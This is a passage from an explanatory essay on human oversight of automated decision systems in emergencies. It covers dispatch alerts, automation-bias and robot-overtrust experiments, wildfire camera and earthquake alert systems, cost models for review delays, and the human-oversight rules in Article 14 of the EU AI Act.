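Nobody appears to have tested a marked transcript with dispatchers. Of the three cardiac arrest studies in Lee and colleagues' review, only the Copenhagen trial compared calls with and without alerts, and its alerts did not include an explanation. *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine* describes commercial systems that extract information from a call and suggest follow-up questions, but calls them investigational.

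A suggested question may be more useful than a marked transcript, because asking the caller to describe each breath gives the dispatcher information about the patient rather than about the software. The Copenhagen protocol already required dispatchers to ask about breathing again after an alert, so the first thing to find out is how often they did. If they rarely asked, a marked phrase might prompt them to. It probably wouldn't help if they usually asked and the caller's answer misled them.

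### Checkable advice with a timer running

An online experiment gives some idea of what people do with a visible intermediate step when they are in a hurry. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose medicines for sick aliens by following a set of rules. In one case, brain fog implied low blood pressure, and low blood pressure with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquillisers. The AI recommended tranquillisers and gave low blood pressure as the reason, which participants could check against the rules.

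The AI recommended the best medicine in about 60% of cases, an acceptable one that covered fewer symptoms in 20%, and a wrong one in 20%. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half of the conditions had on-screen timers, including one that recommended a maximum of 60 seconds per alien. Some participants saw the advice immediately, while others had to give their own answer first. The accuracy score counts an acceptable medicine as half right.

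| | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds per case, no timer | Seconds per case, timer | Poor advice followed, no timer | Poor advice followed, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

With the timer, people who saw the advice first followed much more of the poor advice, although the reason was on the screen and easy to check. Checking it didn't always help, because when the AI recommended a medicine that was acceptable but not the best, its reason was still true. Someone who confirmed only the reason would have accepted the poorer choice, just as participants in the Magentic-UI studies accepted wrong answers after confirming the arithmetic.

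Still, relying on the AI was a reasonable strategy overall. Showing the advice first raised accuracy by 11 points without a timer and by 23 points with one. The gain was larger with a timer because people working alone did so much worse in a hurry. Having people answer before they saw the advice reduced their reliance on poor advice, but under time pressure it added 14 seconds per case and made little difference to accuracy. That delay may be acceptable when choosing a bus route, but it is most of the 20 seconds that the Copenhagen alerts could have saved.

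An earlier experiment with 159 people, who switched between timed and untimed periods, found no significant increase in reliance on poor advice under time pressure. Participants who had been timed kept hurrying after the timers were removed, which probably hid some of the effect. If dispatchers behave similarly, a busy hour could affect how they handle calls in the quieter hour that follows. But dispatchers are trained professionals dealing with real patients, while the participants were solving puzzles for a few dollars. Every participant who received advice also saw the reason for it, so the experiment can't show whether seeing the reason made them more or less careful.

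### Following a robot through smoke

People went further in a physical mock emergency, described in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each of the 26 participants to a meeting room, guiding half of them badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, in some runs it entered the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through, and all 26 followed it.

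In smaller follow-up tests, the researchers told some participants that the robot had broken down, or made it point towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Even when the robot pointed to the dark room, most people didn't leave the way they had come in. Participants questioned the robot only when it made mistakes during the emergency itself.

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that they also offered less alarming explanations. Participants may have known that the danger wasn't real, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the study. Most were students, and a real fire might have made them more or less sceptical.

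A virtual version gave a very different result. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, gave people 30 seconds to leave a simulated office. In the emergency, 71% of people followed the robot if it had guided them efficiently beforehand, compared with 24% if it had taken a detour. But when the unreliable robot displayed "This exit is closer" during the emergency, people followed it about as often as the efficient one. The exit was no closer than the marked alternative, and participants didn't check.

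*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) tested different reasons a robot could give people to follow it, in a similar simulation with a crowd running the other way. About 12% of people followed an unreliable robot that gave no message, compared with 44% when it said it knew the closest exit, although the two exits were equally far away. In a second test, a much longer explanation added about seven seconds to the evacuation and didn't persuade more people.

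These results complicate the case for a marked transcript. A short reason with each alert would probably make dispatchers follow more alerts, but these might include false ones.

### How urgency leads to both errors

The dispatchers in Copenhagen missed cardiac arrests that the software had flagged, while the people in the smoke followed a robot they had just watched fail. One explanation for both is that people in a hurry have less time to revise their first answer. A dispatcher usually has a view of the case before the alert appears, so she keeps to it. Someone who steps out into smoke has no plan yet, so their first answer is to follow the robot.

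Research on advice fits this account. In Swaroop and colleagues' main experiment, time pressure clearly increased reliance on poor advice only when the advice came first. They also cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people who had already given an answer usually relied less on the AI's advice when they had less time to reconsider after seeing it.

The explanation is still an inference, because nobody has produced both errors in the same group by changing only the order. Other differences between the dispatchers and the evacuees could also matter. The dispatchers had professional training, were responsible for the outcome and had seen hundreds of false alarms, while the evacuees had seen the robot fail once.

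If the explanation is right, the timing of a display matters as much as its content. A coordinator who sees the recommended bus route before she has looked at the map will probably adopt it, and a flood warning that arrives after she has briefed the driver may not change her mind. The explanation would also mean that simply urging dispatchers to follow more alerts could replace missed arrests with needless ambulance trips. Training or a marked phrase would help only if it helped dispatchers tell true alerts from false ones, so a new trial should count both the true alerts they dismiss and the false ones they accept.

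## Wildfire cameras and earthquake alerts: checking in minutes or seconds

In California, when software spots possible smoke on a mountain camera, a person confirms it before fire engines leave. The state's earthquake warning system sends alerts to phones automatically after seismometers detect a quake, because in many places the shaking would arrive before anyone could check the alert.

### Confirming smoke on a camera

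The University of California San Diego runs ALERTCalifornia, a network of about 1,300 cameras on peaks, towers and rooftops. Infobae's *California utiliza inteligencia artificial y cientos de cámaras para detectar los incendios* (2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times, describes two cameras at each site. One turns a full circle every two minutes, and emergency staff can point the other anywhere. Software searches the images for smoke and marks anything suspicious. The Los Angeles Times' *Can AI fight wildfires* (2023) shows an example, a red box on a picture of a San Diego County mountain. The software then alerts the command centres of CAL FIRE, the state fire agency, where staff decide whether they are looking at a wildfire, a farmer burning crop waste or fog drifting through a valley.

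Phillip SeLegue, CAL FIRE's intelligence chief, says in the Santa Barbara Independent's *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early* that trained staff review every alert. Unlike someone checking one of RAPID's damage maps, they can zoom in with the second camera and get evidence the software didn't have.

At 2:33 a.m. on 6 July 2025, the software flagged a possible fire near Auburn, east of Sacramento. Nobody had called 911. According to GovTech's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911*, a command centre confirmed the alert and sent engines, and crews put the fire out before it spread beyond 30 by 30 feet.

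People can confirm wildfire alerts quickly. In one Oregon network, two people independently verify each possible fire, and alerts still reach fire authorities in an average of five minutes (University of Oregon, 2026). Arizona's largest utility gets alerts from its camera system an average of about 45 minutes before the first 911 call, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection* (2026). Analysts check those alerts too, but a few minutes of checking still leaves a long lead. The lead is much shorter in cities, where residents report fires almost as soon as they start.

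### How many fires the cameras find

In nearly two months of use in 2023, California's software alerted CAL FIRE to 128 incidents before any 911 call, and 77 of them were fires. In 2024, GovTech reports, the cameras detected 1,668 of the 7,553 wildfires in CAL FIRE's area, 636 of them before any 911 call.

The figures for 2025 conflict. In KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026), SeLegue says the cameras detected 915 fires before the public reported them. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Camera Network Expands Wildfire Detection Across California* quotes him as saying the system alerted CAL FIRE to 3,600 fires, over half of them before any 911 call, which would be more than 1,800. The same article describes the 3,600 as incidents in which the network supported the response, so that total may include fires that someone else found first.

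None of these counts measures how accurately the reviewers judge alerts. To measure that, CAL FIRE would have to publish how many false alerts its staff rejected and how many real fires they dismissed. It could find the dismissed fires by comparing rejected alerts with later fire records, much as the Copenhagen researchers compared emergency calls with the cardiac arrest registry.

Reviewers also can't confirm a fire that never triggers an alert. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) estimates from the cameras' positions that they could have detected at most 49.8% of 817 ignitions in 2024 with a range of 10 km, and at most 92.8% with a range of 32 km. Both figures assume that a camera detects every fire within its range, but a fire at the bottom of a canyon may be out of sight.

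### Filtering alerts before a person sees them

Microsoft, which helped improve ALERTCalifornia's software, says the software processes more than 7 million images a day. Staff can look at only a tiny fraction, so the software has to discard nearly all the images.

Waiting for more evidence can reduce false alarms. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), a fire and smoke detector raised alarms on 52% of harmless video clips. When it had to confirm each detection over time, the rate fell to 4%, and it still detected 23 of the 24 clips that showed fire or smoke. Confirmation takes longer with a rotating camera. If the camera returns to the same view every two minutes, two more looks take four minutes, almost as long as an alert takes on average to reach the fire authorities in Oregon.

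An earlier picture of the same scene also helps. *AI4Fire* (2026) gave six general-purpose AI models 112 pictures of wildfire smoke, taken 5 to 40 minutes after the smoke became visible. The models detected smoke in 51% to 64% of these pictures on their own and in 55% to 74% with an earlier picture for comparison, while raising false alarms on no more than 6% of the smoke-free pictures. The test didn't involve human reviewers, but they would probably also find faint smoke easier to recognise beside a smoke-free picture of the same hill.

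Some images are ambiguous even to experts. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), most false alarms came from things that look like smoke or fire, such as fog in a forest or clouds over mountains. But the researchers couldn't tell whether some small marks near the horizon were distant smoke that nobody had labelled. A reviewer at a command centre would have to zoom in or wait to tell.

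Human confirmation matters more when an alert goes straight to the public. *Governance-Constrained Agentic AI* (2026) simulated drones that watch for wildfires. A system that required human approval had a false public alert rate of 6%, compared with 22% for one that didn't, and took less than 5% longer to detect fires. A simulation can't show how quickly or how well real people would decide whether to approve an alert.

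### Earthquake alerts without a reviewer

An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves followed by slower, more damaging ones. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates on the West Coast, detects the fast waves near the source and tries to warn people before the slower ones arrive.

The damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 km per second. Suppose an alert reaches phones 10 seconds after the earthquake starts. People 35 km away get no warning, and people 100 km away get about 19 seconds. If a reviewer spent 20 seconds confirming the alert before it went out, no one within 105 km would get any warning. These times are illustrative, but no realistic human review would be fast enough for the people closest to the earthquake, who usually face the strongest shaking.

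On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to false readings from five seismometers. Faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres caused three of them. A fourth seismometer malfunctioned, and a fifth, in a city, picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals weren't sufficient. ShakeAlert's operations lead told KQED that this was the system's first completely false alert, although it had sometimes alerted more people than it should have.

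Three of the five readings therefore shared a cause, which made their agreement weak evidence of an earthquake, just as agreement among medical agents is weak evidence when they repeat one another. Software can check for a shared fault much faster than a person can. USGS is changing how the system recognises false triggers but still requires extremely fast alerts.

People check ShakeAlert before and after alerts instead of during them. They decide in advance how strong the evidence for an alert must be, test the software and investigate its mistakes. USGS published its preliminary explanation of the Nevada alert 40 days later. The explanation could still be used to improve the safeguards, but it came too late to help anyone who had received the alert.

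FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* reports that the agency cancelled the alert roughly an hour later, while KQED describes the cancellation as quick. Either way, people had probably already taken cover. Sending alerts automatically is still reasonable, because a false alert usually causes a fright and a short interruption, whereas a late one could lead to deaths.

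Earthquake alert rules could vary with distance. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reports that phones buzzed hundreds of miles away. Damaging waves would take about 85 seconds to travel 300 km, so the software could in principle wait for readings from more stations before alerting phones that far away.

### When a review fits and when it pays

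There is time for a review if

pipeline time + review time + time to act ≤ decision window

Nobody has measured all of these for the flood coordinator's pipeline, but other tasks give rough orders of magnitude. RAPID's stages take about 26 to 90 seconds per case when it restores an image, and people in the Magentic-UI studies took about 4 to 9 minutes to review a web agent's answer. Together, these add up to roughly 4 to 10 minutes.

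Suppose the coordinator has an hour to evacuate the care home. If boarding the residents and driving them out takes 45 minutes, she has time for even the slower review, but if it takes 55 minutes, she has time for only the fastest reviews.

The time people take to act on a warning is easy to underestimate. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a simulation in which participants received a conventional text-message flood warning, and only 42% took the recommended action within 20 minutes.

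Reviewers may have time to check one route even when they can't check a whole city. At one minute each, checking 10,000 buildings would take about 167 person-hours, so finishing in an hour would require 167 people working without a break.

Even when a review fits, the delay may cost more than the review saves. A review pays if

e × c × L > m × t

where e is the probability that the output is wrong, c is the catch rate, L is the loss that catching the error avoids, m is the loss from each minute of delay, and t is the length of the review in minutes.

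For example, if e is 0.1, c is 0.6 and L is 100 units, the expected benefit of a review is 6 units. If each minute of delay loses 0.5 units, the review breaks even at 12 minutes. At 5 units per minute, it breaks even at 1.2 minutes. A review as long as the web agent's would be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

The condition leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. If she wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs, and each of these changes also causes a loss of 100 units, the benefit falls from 6 to 4.2 units. The break-even times then fall to 8.4 minutes and about 50 seconds.

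The catch rate also depends on how much time she has. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 studies, including an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people disagreed with incorrect AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

If disagreeing counts as catching the error, the extra 15 seconds in the example above would add 1.9 units of benefit. If each extra minute reduces the benefit by 5 units, 15 seconds would reduce it by 1.25, so the extra time would be worth taking. At 10 units a minute, the reduction would be 2.5, and a faster, less accurate review would be better.

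In *DisasterLex*, Xiao, Basu and colleagues (2026) warn that emergency staff under time pressure may defer to a model's output instead of using their own expertise. Their system answers questions about Texas disaster data, such as how many hospitals in a county are in flood zones. They think its confident, well-formatted answers could give it more authority than it deserves. They didn't test this, but in the experiment with sick aliens, people who saw the advice first followed poor advice more often when a timer was running.

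Xiao and colleagues say that a qualified analyst should review the outputs before anyone acts on them, and they rule out using the system to generate evacuation orders. Requiring an expert isn't enough if she simply agrees with the system, because her review would then delay action and catch almost none of the system's errors.

Their system gives the analyst something specific to check. One dataset uses −999 to mean that a vulnerability score is missing, and a rule flags such values so that the answer discloses the gap. An analyst in a hurry can act on that more easily than on a general instruction to be careful. Other errors are harder to flag. The best of the seven models they tested scored about 3.6 out of 5 overall, but only 3.0 on questions that required combining several tables.

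### Who should decide to abort a take-off

The harm from a delay can rise abruptly, as it does during a take-off. Before an airliner leaves, its crew works out a decision speed called V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot can stop on the runway. Above V1, there may not be enough runway left to stop, so the standard rule is to continue the take-off. At 75 metres per second, a plausible speed for an airliner near V1, two seconds of hesitation use up 150 metres of runway.

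In a 2000 paper, Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, used a probabilistic model to study who should have final authority when an engine-failure alarm sounds. The alarm may be false, and the pilot may hesitate. Inagaki found that neither the pilot nor the automation should have authority in every situation. The pilot should decide when the plane is well below V1, but the automation should decide just below V1 if the pilot might hesitate.

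A simplified calculation shows why. Assume that a pilot who reacts in time always recognises a false alarm, while the automation aborts after every alarm. Let a be the probability that the alarm is true, h the probability that the pilot aborts too late after a true alarm, B the loss from a late abort and A the loss from an unnecessary one. The automation should have authority if

a × h × B > (1 − a) × A

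Suppose 80% of alarms are true and a late abort is ten times as bad as an unnecessary one. The automation should then make the decision if h, the chance that the pilot would be too late, is above 2.5%. Well below V1, h is close to zero, so the pilot's ability to recognise false alarms matters more than the automation's speed. Just below V1, even a small chance that the pilot hesitates can make automation the better choice.

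Earthquake alerts are a stronger case for automation, because a human reviewer would almost always be too late for people near the source. The case for automating a care home evacuation is much weaker. A flight crew knows V1 before take-off and has only two options. In an evacuation, nobody knows exactly when an underpass will flood, and the coordinator can choose among several routes or keep the residents where they are. If she has 15 minutes to spare, the argument for giving the machine final authority doesn't apply.

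### Alternatives to checking every step

People can do some of the checking before an emergency by approving rules. For example, a county could decide that no bus may use the underpass once a river gauge passes a certain level, whatever the flood map shows. That rule would have kept the care-home bus out of the water despite the faulty map. Planners have time to test such a rule against past floods and to ask drivers about the detours it would cause. But they can't anticipate everything, as the combination of faults behind the Nevada alert shows.

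During an emergency, people can also check only the uncertain outputs. Lim describes a system that sends a recommendation to a municipal operator when confidence is too low or the recommendation may break a policy. *Beyond Detection* (Mousist, Delgado de Robles Martín and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to satellites. A small model screens each image, and more specialised agents analyse it only if the small model flags a possible fire or flood. If software sent 5% of 10,000 damaged buildings to a person, reviewing them at one minute each would take a little over eight hours, compared with 167 hours for all of them.

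The saving depends on the software being uncertain when it is wrong, but the flood detector could be very confident that the hidden underpass was dry. Average accuracy can also hide a weakness in the cases that matter most. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* set a threshold to detect 95% of all images with fire or smoke. Its two detectors found over 99% of images with both fire and smoke but only about 91% to 92% of those with smoke alone, which is often the first sign of a fire. A service should therefore also review a random sample of its software's high-confidence outputs.

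Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving people more time when the AI's confidence is low and less when it is high. This policy reduced people's tendency to stick with the AI's prediction, especially when combined with explanations, but it has the same weakness, because mistakes the AI makes with high confidence would get the least scrutiny.

When an AI's confidence is unreliable, how easily people can undo an action is a better guide to how much review it needs. A fire engine can turn back from a false alarm, so a quick look at the smoke is enough to send one. Evacuating a town deserves a longer review. Patrick Roberts, a researcher at RAND, points out in América TeVé's *EEUU usa inteligencia artificial para combatir incendios forestales* that when AI correctly detects a fire, people still have to decide whether to send help, keep watching or evacuate.

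Starting with reversible steps can also make time for a review. The coordinator could have staff board the residents while she compares the flood map with the photograph. If boarding early reduced the harm from each minute of delay from 5 units to 0.5, the break-even time in the earlier example would rise from 1.2 minutes to 12. Boarding them during the review is probably the best option for the care home, provided that it doesn't endanger frail residents.

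Even reversible steps have drawbacks. Roberts notes that false alarms take up time and attention, and a fire engine sent to a patch of fog will take longer to reach a real fire. Lim proposes limiting how many people an automated public warning can reach and giving staff a period in which to withdraw it. Limiting reach makes sense for a shelter notice that might be wrong, but doing the same for an earthquake alert could be deadly.

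A stop control works only if the person watching can notice the problem, use the control in time and stop the action safely. Once a plane taking off passes V1, stopping is more dangerous than continuing. The coordinator may be able to radio the bus driver until the bus reaches the underpass, but she has to learn about the water first, and the driver needs somewhere safe to turn around.

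## European law on human oversight of emergency dispatch

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) will soon require a stop control on new AI systems that rank emergency calls or choose which ambulance to send. This is part of the human oversight that the Act requires for uses of AI it classes as high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the company that develops the system (the "provider"), and fewer on the emergency service that uses it (the "deployer").

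### Which emergency systems are high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses. Point 5(d), quoted in the European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls. It also covers AI that dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, sets priorities for dispatching them, or triages emergency patients.

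The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of software that is high-risk and software that is not. One high-risk example transcribes a call as it happens, compares it with past calls and helps the call-taker recognise a life-threatening emergency, which closely matches the Copenhagen cardiac arrest software. Software that only transcribes a call and picks out keywords is not high-risk. A program that recommends where to send wildfire crews is high-risk, but one that models how a wildfire might spread is not. The care-home route might fall outside point 5(d), since a bus is not obviously an emergency first response service.

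The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, so a provider can't avoid the classification by adding a human approval step. But human involvement can help a provider show that a system does only narrow or preparatory work, which may qualify for an exemption. For example, the Commission would exempt a program that interprets flood data to help position crews in advance, if analysts and the commander confirm its assessment.

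The Commission treats linked components, including AI agents, as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so splitting a system into harmless-looking parts doesn't avoid the high-risk classification either.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The oversight rules are in Article 14, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

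Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) collects cases that show how several of these can fail. It was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The cases are useful for testing the clauses, though the paper doesn't interpret the law.

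Clause (a) covers understanding what the system can and can't do, and monitoring it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies. A dispatcher using software like Copenhagen's should know that it often misses cardiac arrests when the caller reports normal breathing. Knowing this is much more useful to her than knowing the software's average accuracy.

Clause (b) requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not prevent it. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and experienced readers were susceptible too.

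Under clause (c), overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. For a dispatcher, such a tool might be a confidence score or a transcript with the important words marked. These tools can also lead to worse decisions. In another experiment the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described on paper. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

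Clause (d) covers the power to disregard, override or reverse an output, or not to use the system at all. Formally having this power may make little difference in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, and advisers could change the result. According to the EDPS, the advisers had too many cases and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes.

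Clause (e) requires a way to intervene in the system or bring it to a halt in a safe state. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) object that a safe state may not exist once an agent has done something irreversible. In dispatch, stopping the ranking software could leave 30 callers waiting in no particular order. The provider and the emergency service would have to agree beforehand on a fallback, perhaps listing callers in order of arrival. Stopping the software also wouldn't recover the minutes an ambulance had lost by driving to the wrong address.

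### One call through a dispatch pipeline

Suppose a pipeline transcribes each call, ranks its urgency and proposes an ambulance. A man phones because his wife has collapsed, and says she "isn't breathing properly". The pipeline transcribes this as "is breathing properly". The ranking stage therefore puts the call in the second-highest urgency class. The final stage proposes an ambulance 18 minutes away and keeps one 6 minutes away free for a more urgent call.

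A dispatcher who sees only "class 2, 18 minutes" has no reason to object. She would need something from each stage:

| Stage | What the overseer needs to see | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | The text, with doubtful words marked, and a way to replay them | The lost "n't" |
| Urgency ranking | The words that most affected the rank, and the system's confidence | The rank depends on "breathing properly" |
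| Ambulance proposal | The address, the other free ambulances and their arrival times | A much closer ambulance is available |

Who does the overseeing also matters. The call-taker heard the man, so she could spot the wrong word at a glance if she had time to look. A dispatcher in another room, who receives only the text, might see nothing wrong with the sentence and approve the rank.

Article 14 doesn't mention intermediate outputs, so it doesn't expressly require the provider to display the transcript or the reasons for the rank. But there is a good argument that it requires some of this indirectly, because the overseer must be able to detect anomalies and interpret the output correctly, and she can't do either with only a rank and an arrival time. The provider might reply that a confidence score and good training are enough, because paragraph 4 requires only what is appropriate and proportionate.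 Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle this authoritatively.

On the Commission's reading, all three stages form one high-risk system because the transcription tool feeds the ranking, although a transcription tool used alone falls outside point 5(d). The provider therefore couldn't avoid the requirements for high-risk systems by arguing that the fault was in the transcription.

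Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to approve each output. Clauses (d) and (e) require only that a person can intervene. A pipeline that sent the ambulance automatically while a dispatcher watched, ready to redirect it, could in principle comply. One that stopped for approval at all three stages could also comply, but at ten seconds each, the approvals would take more time than the Copenhagen alerts could have saved.

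The Act requires human confirmation for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd from camera footage, but has no similar rule for dispatching ambulances. Under paragraph 5, the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. They have to verify the resulting identification but not the steps that led to it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate.

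An emergency service could still choose to have two people check some decisions. The EDPS distinguishes between having a second person review the first one's decision and having two people judge independently at the same time. It considers the independent version better suited to fast, safety-critical work because neither person's view influences the other's. Both people would need access to the call, since two dispatchers reading the same faulty transcript would probably make the same mistake.

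### Logs and the emergency service's duties

High-risk systems must also log events automatically. If the log includes the transcript, an investigator can trace the wrong ambulance back to a missing "n't". This may prevent a repeat of the error, but it comes too late to help the woman who collapsed. The EDPS has the same reservation about reviewing samples of past decisions.

The emergency service must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and suspend its use if risks to health, safety or fundamental rights arise. Gardhouse and colleagues consider these duties minimal. They argue that the Act requires a provider to specify oversight measures but doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to put them into practice.

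This gap matters more for some measures than for others. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, so a dispatch service would struggle to justify ignoring an instruction to confirm the address with the caller. It could more easily dispute an instruction to employ a second dispatcher on every shift.

Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, also have to assess how certain high-risk systems will affect fundamental rights before using them. The assessment covers who might be harmed, how, and what the organisation will do if they are. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that these assessments are done once or periodically, while an agent's behaviour may change between them.

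The Act originally also required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to help staff learn about it, and they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The weaker wording is unfortunate for dispatchers, because the Copenhagen researchers thought the ones they studied had needed more training.

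### When the rules apply

The EU had planned to apply the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law passed in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including emergency dispatch. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

If a type of system is already lawfully on the market at the cut-off date, it can stay in use, and its provider can keep supplying it, without complying with Article 14 until its design changes significantly. *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, gives the cut-off as 2 December 2027. According to the European Commission, systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. On those dates, a public ambulance service could start using a dispatch system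 in November 2027 and run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied to it.

Guidance is also incomplete. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of the year. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the technical standards, which Gardhouse and colleagues expected in the last quarter of 2026. The standards may leave providers a lot of discretion. The one on accuracy, for example, describes how to measure accuracy but sets no minimum.

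### An override button and no time to use it

The main weakness of Article 14 is that it can require a provider to build an override button but can't ensure that dispatchers have the time or attention to use it. Dispatchers in Copenhagen had full authority to act on the software's alerts but still missed some of the cardiac arrests it flagged.

Gardhouse and colleagues think the problem is worse for agents, which can act faster than people can follow and in situations nobody anticipated. In their view, Article 14 naively assumes that people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. They add that close supervision is expensive and removes much of the reason for using an agent.

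Article 14(3) of the AI Act requires human oversight to be commensurate with a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so supervision need not be constant. A service that has only seconds to act can use a different form of oversight from a benefits office that has weeks. This flexibility answers the objection that compliance is impossible, but it is less helpful in deciding what to do in an emergency. Missing a cardiac arrest is about as serious as an error can be, which justifies a careful check, but there is almost no time for one.

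One way to reconcile them is to let the pipeline raise a call's urgency automatically but require a person's confirmation before it ranks a collapse below the top class. The man's call would then have stopped at the one point where the call-taker could correct it. This would also cause more false alarms and more interruptions.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lets an organisation check overseers' time and attention. Its items include whether overseers have a maximum workload per shift, whether anyone measures their reaction times, and whether they can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. It is a self-assessment for EU institutions, so ambulance services don't have to use it. A call-taker would fail the item that overseers should have no other tasks while they oversee, because she also has to handle the call. To meet this item,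 a service would have to give the oversight to someone else, who would then need to hear the call.

The checklist also recommends planting errors, where this is safe, and recording how quickly and accurately people respond. An ambulance service could use simulated calls to measure how often its dispatchers catch errors like the missing "n't". Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but it sets no minimum catch rate. In 2025 the EDPS called for standard measures of how well oversight works. Its checklist adds that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the organisation shouldn't put it into use until it has dealt with the underlying risks.
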